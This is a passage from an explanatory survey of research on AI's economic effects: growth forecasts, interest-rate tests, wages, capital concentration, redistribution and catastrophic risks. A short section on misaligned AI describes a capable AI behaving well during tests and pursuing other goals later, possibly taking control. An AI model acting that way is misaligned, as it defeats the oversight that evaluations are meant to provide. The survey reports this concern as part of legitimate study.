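| Korinek and colleagues | Year to January 2030 | Model, three scenarios without probabilities | Growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
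| Wachter and Wachter | To 2030 | Model fitted to AI investment, with up to two more booms | 5 to 58 points of extra GDP in total |
| Jones and Tonetti | To 2075 or 2040 | Model of weak links, with slow or fast improvement in machines | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or about 10% by 2040 |
| Musk | Five or six years from 2026 | Personal prediction | Growth of 12–15% a year |
| MacAskill and Moll's bet | To the end of 2033 | Odds of four to one | Fair if there is a 20% chance of 15% growth per person in one year |
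| Epoch AI | 2027 | Model in which investors spend $25 trillion at the start | Growth of 23% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | This century | Review of arguments, if AI can replace workers | About an even chance of 30% growth a year |

Fewer of these forecasts conflict than it might seem. Growth could stay near 2.3% until 2029, as the professional forecasters expect, and still reach 15% in 2033. The clearest conflict is over the 2040s. If AI can do most work by 2030, the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect growth of 3.5% fifteen years later, while Erdil and Besiroglu think growth is about as likely as not to reach 30% at some point this century.

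### Interest rates and share prices

Financial markets could reveal what investors expect over longer periods. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) as a test. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today. Neither do people who expect AI to kill them. In both cases lenders would demand higher rates. The standard formula for the case of growth is

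$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\theta$ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If $\theta$ is one, a certain rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise interest rates by 28 percentage points. In 2026 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter, so investors are clearly not counting on an explosion.

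The test is much weaker if investors are unsure whether growth will explode. A safe bond pays the same amount either way, and its owner values the money far more if growth doesn't explode. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that people will be a hundred times richer in 30 years, and otherwise expect 2% growth. With $\theta$ at one, the 30-year interest rate rises by only about 0.7 percentage points. A much larger explosion would hardly raise the rate further, because the bond's payout is already worth very little to someone a hundred times richer. Even a 50% chance raises the rate by little more than two points.

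Wachter and Wachter find the same pattern in their model. Expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, because people also want protection in case the booms never come. Government borrowing and central banks can easily move rates by that much. A yield of 2.7% is therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider an explosion nearly certain, but only weak evidence that they put its chance below the bet's 20%.

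Share prices seem to imply more optimism. In May 2026 the dividends of large American companies were about 1% of their share prices. If investors require a return of about 8% a year, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year for a very long time. The 8% comes from Wachter and Wachter, who assume that shareholders demand five percentage points more than the safe rate. If shareholders demand only three points more, the implied growth is less than 5%. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, and counting those payments would lower the implied growth further. Neither test can show whether investors have thought carefully about AI.

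### Adoption and productivity statistics

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to census survey figures cited by Korinek and colleagues. The firms using AI employed 32% of workers, because large firms were more likely to use it. Both figures overstate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI only for a few emails a week. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that people used AI on only about a tenth of the occasions when it could help.

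Such limited use would barely affect official productivity figures. According to the paper's inputs for mid-2026, AI had raised total factor productivity by a total of 0.25% to 0.4%. Productivity normally grows by about 1% a year, and the difference between good and bad years is larger than AI's whole contribution so far. GDP doesn't show AI's effect on productivity any more clearly. It grew by 2.2% in the year to the end of 2025, and Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI spending accounted for about a fifth of that growth, but this came mostly from building data centers rather than from productivity gains from using AI.

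Nobody can tell from today's statistics whether the economy is heading for a modest future or an extreme one. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios all start from the same figures in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. In the year to January 2030, total factor productivity would grow by 1.2% in the modest scenario, 2.3% in the substantial one and 7.3% in the extreme one. Statisticians could easily mistake the first for an ordinary year and the second for a very good one. The extreme scenario would be obvious by then, but it would already be under way.

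Data on how much work people do with AI would give an earlier warning. By the paper's formulas, AI's share of all work would rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 1.9% in mid-2027 in the modest scenario and about 4.5% in the extreme one. Surveys that cover only whether firms use AI can't measure this share well. AI companies could measure it better, because they have records of what their customers use AI for.

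## Wages and ownership

A productivity explosion would not automatically make workers richer. Their average wage depends on how much the economy produces and on the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers:

$$\text{average wage} = \text{labor share} \times \text{output per worker}$$

If output per worker rises tenfold and the labor share falls from 60% to 6%, the average wage doesn't change. It doubles if the share falls only to 12%, and halves if the share falls to 3%. (In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the rise in GDP almost exactly makes up for the fall in the labor share.)

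In most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, automating production pushes labor's share of income toward zero. Wages could still rise because output also grows. Trammell and Korinek think economists can say little today about which effect would be larger in the long run. Economists who give firmer answers rely on stronger assumptions.

### Running out of human tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. Workers stay scarce as long as there are enough machines for the tasks machines can do. If one machine can do one worker's job, this takes more than nine machines per worker when machines can do 90% of tasks, and more than 99 when they can do 99%. If automation outpaces the supply of machines, people compete with machines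 for the same tasks, and their wage falls to what a machine earns.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
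| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly, then slowly | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

With the paper's settings, when wages collapse, they fall to a little over a third of their starting level. In the two AGI scenarios, they stay there while output grows by 18% a year.

Even if people never run out of tasks, the pace of automation affects their wages. With the same settings, long-run wage growth is twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, as long as that rate is below 9% a year. Above 9%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti's historical rate for American business, just under 2% a year, is well below 9%. Automating nearly all of American business in ten years would require machines to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining tasks each year, and if that pace continued, wages in the model would collapse.

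Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assumed that mineral owners receive 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peaked after about ten years. After about 25 years, people were competing directly with machines, although there were still tasks that machines couldn't do. But that simulation leaves out technological progress other than automation. In another version, AI also speeds up research, which raises the earnings of both workers and owners.

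### Pay tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power, but computing power is limited. A person's work is then worth the computing power it saves. If replacing a bookkeeper for a year takes $30,000 of computing, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than that. AI eventually takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing science. People may keep jobs in hospitality, crafts or live performance because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere, but their pay is limited in the same way, since employers would switch to AI if it cost less.

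In Restrepo's model, wages stop growing while the economy continues to expand, and the labor share approaches zero. But total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they would stay in the AI economy only if they earned at least as much there. An individual whose skill used to be scarce could still lose a great deal, because this argument applies only to workers as a group.

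Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one in which people produce everything using only their own skills. Korinek and Suh start with machines that already make workers more productive, and in their model wages fall to exactly what people would earn without machines. Workers who left the AI economy today would need tractors, buildings and land, and would have to outbid the owners of robots for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, but expects AI to increase the supply of many of them.

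The cost of computing could fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the bookkeeper's $30,000 limit would fall to about $2,300 after one year and $180 after two. However, these tests are much narrower than a job. Cheaper AI also lowers the prices of things people buy with their wages.

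### Wages below subsistence

Wages could fall below the minimum that people need to stay alive, according to Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett guesses that there is about a one-in-three chance of this by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125. The argument uses a standard formula for the wage:

$$w = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}$$

Here $A$ is technology, $L$ is labor, including AI that does the same work, and $K$ is physical capital such as factories and roads. The exponents $a$ and $b$ add up to less than one because production also needs land and other resources that investment can't increase.

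In the short run, AI workers might multiply faster than factories. If $a$ is two thirds, eight times as much labor with the same capital and technology would cut wages in half. Cutting them by 95% would take 8,000 times as much labor. So in this formula, wages would fall below subsistence early only if labor grew far more than capital, and AI would probably limit that gap by helping to build factories too.

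In the long run, land is the constraint. If landowners receive 5% of income, a thousandfold increase in both labor and capital lowers wages by about 29%. A 41% improvement in technology would offset that, and technology would probably improve much more during such an expansion. Barnett accepts that this could raise wages for many years, but expects them to fall once technology approaches its physical limits.

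In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labor became scarce again. AI that could replace workers would remove this floor. The lowest sustainable wage would then depend on the energy an AI system needs, which could be less than a person needs.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they would give up less of other goods than AI would to produce it. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI system gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, and the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person cooks and trades meals for reports at any rate between one and ten reports per meal.

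The person can therefore always find some trade, but the pay may be tiny. The AI system could cook the same meal in 36 seconds, so an hour of the person's work is worth at most a hundredth of an hour of the AI system's time. The person can earn at most $5 an hour if the AI system's time costs $500 an hour, and at most ten cents if it costs $10. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that ten cents will buy a meal. Barnett adds that food could become expensive if AI companies competed with farmers for land.

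AI might also do the tasks at which people have an advantage. Restrepo explains that when two partners trade two goods and one partner is far larger, the larger one makes both goods and sets their prices. For example, a few million human cooks couldn't meet the demand for cooking in an economy that doubles every year, so AI would have to cook too.

### Work that people want from people

The opposing case is that people would pay for human work because a person does it, as in the "relational sector" that Imas described to Patel. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* argues that audiences want podcasts and art from other people, and that AI art will make human art more valuable. It also notes that farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and employs about 1% today, while people moved into jobs nobody had imagined. That history is weaker evidence about transformative AI, because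 machines couldn't do most of the new jobs.

A modest preference for human work could maintain the average wage. If output per worker rises tenfold, the average wage rises as long as more than 6% of income still goes to workers. If output rises a hundredfold, the threshold is 0.6%. Korinek and Suh find that wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge.

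Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist or doctor if a team of superhuman AI experts were available at any hour. This is more convincing for medicine than for sports or religious services, where the human is part of what people pay for. Even if demand for human work stayed high, a few stars might earn most of the money. Korinek and Suh find that when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group can earn ever more while automation makes most people's labor much less valuable. A high average wage would then do little for the typical worker.

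### Who would own the machines

People can also live on income from property. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predict that full automation will make most people much better off even if wages collapse, partly because people earn money from investments. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this view. Their prediction also depends on who owns the investments.

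In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become extremely unequal. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality grows with each generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until wars or other shocks interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people built more machines, there weren't enough workers to use them all, so each machine earned less and wages rose. Robots that don't need workers would remove this check on inequality.

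Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Much of what poorer households own is housing, which would benefit little from automation.

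High returns would widen these gaps faster. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90% of its returns while the other reinvests 50%. If both earn 5% a year, the first family is 1.8 times as rich as the second after 30 years. If both earn 30%, it is almost 20 times as rich. The rich may also earn higher returns, since the most promising companies are often closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

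Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive, globally coordinated tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality of wealth and pretax income.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labor share can fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly, or investment must stay profitable however much capital already exists. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top of that, investment stays profitable only if each new dollar of capital always earns at least 33 cents a year.

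Binder's estimates suggest that automated factories could pass this test at first, since each dollar of industrial capital could produce about 60 cents of new capital a year if labor were free. They probably couldn't pass it forever, because land and other resources would run short, so Albrecht is right that a labor share of exactly zero is a special case. But Albrecht also describes an intermediate case in which capital receives up to 70% of income, which would halve workers' current share.

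Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, they will invest less until pre-tax returns rise enough to cover the tax. Workers would then have fewer machines to work with, so they would earn less. This is a serious objection while people still work with machines. Once machines can fully replace people, wages no longer depend on how many machines there are, and the tax's main harm is slower growth.

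Trammell and Patel accept the slower growth. In the simple growth formula for a fully automated economy, if annual output equals the capital stock and 5% of capital wears out each year, cutting saving from 25% to 20% of output lowers annual growth from 20% to 15%. After 20 years, output would be 16 times its starting level instead of 38 times. That is less than half as much output, but people would still be far richer than before.

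Other critics reject the assumptions behind the whole debate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists several that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that courts protect property of any size, and that a human government can still collect taxes. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, they would eventually own nearly everything. Stratechery also calls it implausible that people would still control such capable AI under today's property laws. The essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* extends the criticism to most economic models of a world with AGI, which change a few numbers but keep the basic structure of society.

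This criticism limits what the models can predict. Trammell and Patel show how wealth would become concentrated if property law survived, but they give little reason to think it would survive. They do argue that voters could keep control of the state, though people might lose political power once nobody needs their labor. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI that can replace workers would weaken society's incentives to care about people.

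### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who could produce much more with modern equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end if robots can do the work, because a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Each country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital its people owned at the start.

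Natural resources would help some countries, but resource owners receive only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of those in South Africa. A government whose citizens own little would have to tax foreign investors, who could build their next factory elsewhere.

### The cost of paying everyone

A productivity explosion would make it much cheaper to support people who earn no wages. In the United States, median income is roughly half of output per person. If output rose tenfold and the population stayed the same, paying everyone today's median income would take about 5% of output.

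| Rise in output | Share of output needed | Share of consumer spending, if people consume half of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| 2 times | 25% | 50% |
| 3 times | 17% | 33% |
| 10 times | 5% | 10% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 1% |

The payments would be on top of existing public services and would have to rise if housing or human care became more expensive. Someone with no other income would live about as well as the median American today but have only a twentieth of the average income at that time.

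The early years would be the hardest. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, and by then output may not have risen nearly enough to make the payments easy to afford.

Paying everyone in the world half of American output per person, or about $43,000, would cost far more. World output is about $14,000 per person, so the payments would take about 31% of world output even if it rose tenfold.

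### Ways of sharing the output

**Taxes on capital.** If the capital stock were worth one year's output, a yearly tax of 5% on its value would raise the 5% of output in the example. The main difficulty is that investors can shift their capital to countries with lower taxes, and high growth makes this easier. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at returns of 5% a year, or within a year at returns of 100%. A tax on land and natural resources avoids this problem because owners can't move them, but taking all the income from them would raise at most about 5% of output.

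Mowshowitz reports the economist Tom Holden's objection that a tax on spending would harm investment less than a tax on capital. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. In the example, the tax would have to take a tenth of consumer spending. But wealth and the power it brings would still become more concentrated. If the tax were progressive, the rich might also delay spending until a later government lowered it.

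**Public ownership.** Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. A public fund with 10% of all shares would receive 10% of dividends however fast the economy grew. But to keep its share of the economy, it would have to reinvest as large a fraction of its returns as private owners do. If the economy doubled every year and the fund paid out all its returns, its share would halve every year. The main difficulty is that whoever ran a large enough fund would have power over much of the economy.

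A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would reach people who own nothing, but it needs funding. Korinek points out in *The economics of transformative AI* that today's tax system depends on people earning wages, so tax revenue could fall just as more people needed support. The payment would also have to grow with output. If it rose only with prices while the economy grew by 30% a year, it would lose half its value relative to the average income every 2.6 years.

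**Windfall commitments.** An AI company could promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. The promise costs little when the company makes it and could provide a great deal of money after a productivity explosion. But the company might later try to escape it, and the largest profits might go to someone else. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railroads went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, with only a small part going to the railroads' owners and engineers.

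## The range of outcomes

A productivity explosion would change much more than incomes. The best outcomes include cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, the worst include human extinction, and some of the same inventions could lead to either.

### Disease and aging

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He meant AI that does nearly all of a biologist's work, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out.

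Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. One example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about CRISPR, which is part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. If better researchers would have noticed sooner, many similar discoveries may be waiting, and AI could pursue hundreds at once. Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up but doubts a hundredfold one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

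In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty replies that the main obstacles are physical. Putting new DNA into cells takes up to a week, human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Biologists often can't tell whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling its experiment. AI can't deduce facts like these from existing data.

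McCarty also suggests ways to speed up the work, such as cheaper DNA and a bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes instead of every 20. Amodei expects AI to invent better tools of this kind, so the two disagree mostly about how slow the first few years would be.

New drugs would still need clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. As a rule, a drug with a tenth of the effect needs a trial with a hundred times as many patients. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, within nine months.

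Aging is harder. Generations' *The end of aging as we know it* argues that even a therapy that lengthened life by 50% would take at least 50 years to prove. Proving the full effect would take that long, but doctors could detect a large benefit much sooner. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If a therapy halved that rate, a one-year trial with 10,000 70-year-olds in each group would record about 200 deaths in the untreated group and 100 in the treated group. A therapy that worked only if people started it in their thirties would take much longer to test.

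### Plenty and purpose

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine enough material abundance to give everyone a way of life that today's billionaires would envy. Ending poverty would take far less. Giving every person in the world ten dollars a day would cost about a quarter of today's world output, or 2.6% if output rose tenfold. Whether poor people received the money would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them. Some things, such as houses on a particular beach, would stay scarce however much output rose.

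In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted, in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, that living standards in the leading countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century and that people would then need to work only 15 hours a week. He feared that they would not know what to do with their free time. Incomes have risen about as much as he predicted, but full-time employees still work more than twice those hours. People evidently used most of the gain to buy more, so wealth by itself doesn't end work. AI could end work even for people who want to keep working, by doing their jobs better and more cheaply.

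Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do if they no longer needed to work. Losing paid work is the easier problem, because many retired people live well without it. But advanced technology could also remove the practical reasons for unpaid effort. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a robot might teach children better than their parents could.

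People could still set themselves goals for their own sake, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of dropping the ball into the hole by hand. This works less well for someone who became a doctor to cure people, because treating patients who don't need a doctor is a poor replacement. Friendship is safer, since a friend wants the company of a particular person. Most people would probably accept some loss of purpose in return for an end to hunger and disease.

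### Digital people

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky uses a hypothetical technology to show how strange an advanced world could be. A digital person is a computer simulation of a particular human being that lives in a virtual environment and reacts to it as the original would. Nobody knows how to make one, but it might become possible if science sped up greatly.

Digital people could copy themselves, as people could with the Duplicator, and they could also run faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a digital person would live through 4,000 years in a four-year presidential term. Copies would also make it easier to test choices about how to live. Someone unsure about meditation could have a copy try it for several years, then ask the copy whether it was worth it. Researchers could pay New Yorkers to have their copies move to Chicago, then compare the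 copies with the originals who stayed.

Whoever controlled a virtual environment would decide what its inhabitants experienced. Digital people with good protections could live without hunger, disease or violence, because the software could prevent all three. Without protections, anyone who owned a server could copy people, force them to work or torture them. A dictator would never grow old, and could program the environment to return to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take power. The same method could protect basic rights permanently. Karnofsky therefore thinks such a world could be very good or very bad, and that its first rules might determine which it becomes.

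Those rules would depend on questions that nobody can answer yet. Karnofsky argues that digital people would probably be conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that scientists don't know what makes anything conscious, so society might create vast numbers of digital beings before agreeing on whether they can suffer. Companies would also have reasons to mislead people, because an AI companion would sell better if it seemed to have feelings and an AI worker would cause less trouble if it denied having any.

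Voting would be another problem. If every copy had a vote, a million digital people who doubled their number each day by copying themselves could outvote today's humans in about two weeks.

### Misaligned AI and new weapons

Karnofsky's biggest worry about an explosion is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he explains that if such AI took control, people would no longer decide most other questions about the future.

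The danger comes from companies training AI by rewarding answers that seem good to the people or programs judging them. When the judges are wrong, training rewards the AI for agreeing with them. A capable AI might then behave well during tests and pursue other goals later, when many copies of it were running factories, laboratories and computer networks. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is evidence of serious concern, but researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the chance.

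People could also use obedient AI to make new weapons. Engineers might build drones the size of large beetles, carrying poison or explosives. Enough to attack everyone alive would fit in about one large aircraft hangar. Biologists might create bacteria from mirror-image molecules, which the human immune system could hardly fight. An industrial explosion could also produce many more familiar weapons, including nuclear ones.

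New technology could provide defenses too, such as ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air. But defenses help only if people install them before an attack, and some create dangers of their own. A country close to perfecting a missile shield might tempt its rivals to attack while their missiles could still get through.

### Power in a few hands

Dictators today need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a government with automated forces would no longer depend on them. It could also regularly replace its AI staff with fresh copies of the same loyal system to keep that loyalty from fading. A company or a small group inside a government might seize power in the same way.

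Fast growth would make small leads more important. If two countries follow the same path one year apart, the leader is 3% richer when both grow by 3% a year, and twice as rich when both double their output every year. If growth keeps accelerating, the leader's relative lead also grows. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the leader's economy goes from 20 times the size of the other to about 150 times one period later.

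Giving many groups access to powerful AI would make it harder for one of them to dominate, but it could also help more people obtain dangerous weapons. Karnofsky cites Bostrom's worry that cheap biological tools might one day allow anyone with basic training to kill millions. Surveillance poses a similar problem, because the same system can find both terrorists and dissidents.

### Losing influence gradually

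People could also lose control without a coup or an AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

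Nobody would have to plan this, and each step might look sensible to the people taking it. If automated firms made better decisions, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to them. Companies that grew rich this way could lobby against laws that protected human jobs and use AI to influence public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. For example, if American output rose a hundredfold and consumer spending rose tenfold, consumer spending's share of output would fall from 70% to 7%. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford food.

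Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but largely leave out resistance that could stop the process, such as strikes, bans or political movements. People might react strongly to AI's expected effects long before most of those effects happened. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic and political pressures to weaken it.

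The timing of resistance may matter more than its strength. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, so people have the most bargaining power before AI can do most jobs. After that, they would depend more on laws they had already passed. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth loss of influence seem less likely, but the future isn't clearly safer, because resistance could also lead to serious conflict.

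### A century of events in a decade

Even with good intentions, governments might not keep up. To show why, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast:

| Event | Actual date | Date in the faster century |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | 1931 | Late 1925 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission | 1938 | Mid-1926 |
| Start of the Manhattan Project | 1942 | October 1926 |
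| First test of an atomic bomb | 1945 | Early 1927 |
| Cuban missile crisis | 1962 | Late 1928 |
| First people on the Moon | 1969 | Mid-1929 |

If events had been compressed into a tenth of the time, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have taken 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks."

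A tenfold speedup in technology could be a problem because human thought might not speed up with it. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same history would take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Many institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, partly because it had to give 15 days' notice. If events moved ten times as fast, a one-month delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does today. AI could prepare the evidence in minutes, but officials would still need time to understand it and decide whether to trust it.

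### What decides the outcome

Karnofsky rejects the view that AI would only bring forward the future people would have reached anyway, because AI could change who has power and could have goals of its own. If that view were right, there would be little special to prepare for. Speed could also change the order of events. A new virus that is cheap to make, for example, is much less dangerous if it arrives after good vaccines and protective equipment.

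The outcome therefore depends first on whether developers can make AI do what people intend, but also on how many people control that AI and whether defenses arrive before new weapons. AI systems might eventually help with all of these problems, but some decisions have to be made before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power. Two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI both have a reason to sign. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from signing.

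### How much risk would faster growth justify?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value, measured by $\theta$ in the earlier formula for interest rates. If $\theta$ is one, each doubling of income improves life by the same amount. If it is two, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so even infinite income could improve life only by a limited amount.

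In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. With $\theta$ at one, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.
2. One more year of AI therefore has an expected cost of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. The benefit is 10%, so society should continue.
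3. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with consumption. When it is worth ten years' consumption, the cost is also 10%, and society should stop.
4. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is $6 + \ln c$, where $c$ is consumption compared with today's. It reaches ten when $\ln c = 4$, which makes people about 55 times as rich.
5. At 10% growth, compounded continuously, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years is $e^{-0.01 \times 40}$, or about 67%.

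Society would thus accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\theta$ is two, the value of life rises much faster, so society should stop using the AI after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12% from the start, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up the two risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

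A second version treats the risk as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting, with and without a halving of the death rate:

| How quickly income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
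|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| $\theta$ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| $\theta$ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With $\theta$ at two or three, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, because both bring people close to the upper limit on utility. Longer lives make a much larger difference. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra television does. For any one person, avoiding death from cancer is the same kind of gain as avoiding death from AI. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends more on Amodei's predictions about medicine than on any forecast of GDP.

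### Measuring a better life

The low figures in the table assume a fixed limit to how much consumption can improve life. Trammell and Jones (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *When GDP Misleads*. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 at 58 of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More of the goods available then would not have helped him. New goods can raise the limit, and if AI brought many of them, faster growth would be worth more risk than the table suggests.

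GDP is a poor guide to this kind of gain. Suppose productivity grows by 5% a year in food and 1% in string quartets. Because of the cost disease described earlier, measured growth falls toward 1%. If nobody had invented the string quartet, growth would have stayed at 5%, but people would have been worse off. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that the better of two possible futures may often be the one with slower GDP growth.

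Trammell and Jones propose measuring well-being by what people pay to stay alive. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with one more death per 10,000 workers, they value a statistical life at $10 million. That value could rise because life has improved or because a dollar means less to richer people, so the method uses interest rates to separate the two:

$$g_W = g_{VSL} + \rho - i$$

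Here $g_W$ is the growth of lifetime well-being, $g_{VSL}$ is the growth in the value of a statistical life, $\rho$ is people's impatience and $i$ is the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones get 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. Over 84 years, that is about a sevenfold increase in lifetime well-being. Their other main estimate is about fivefold, while the usual method, based on consumption, gives only a doubling.

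The result is too sensitive to its assumptions to replace GDP yet. If the right interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, quotes another caveat from the paper, that people may pay more to avoid death because fewer of them believe in heaven, even if their lives are no better.

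### Future generations, consent and delay

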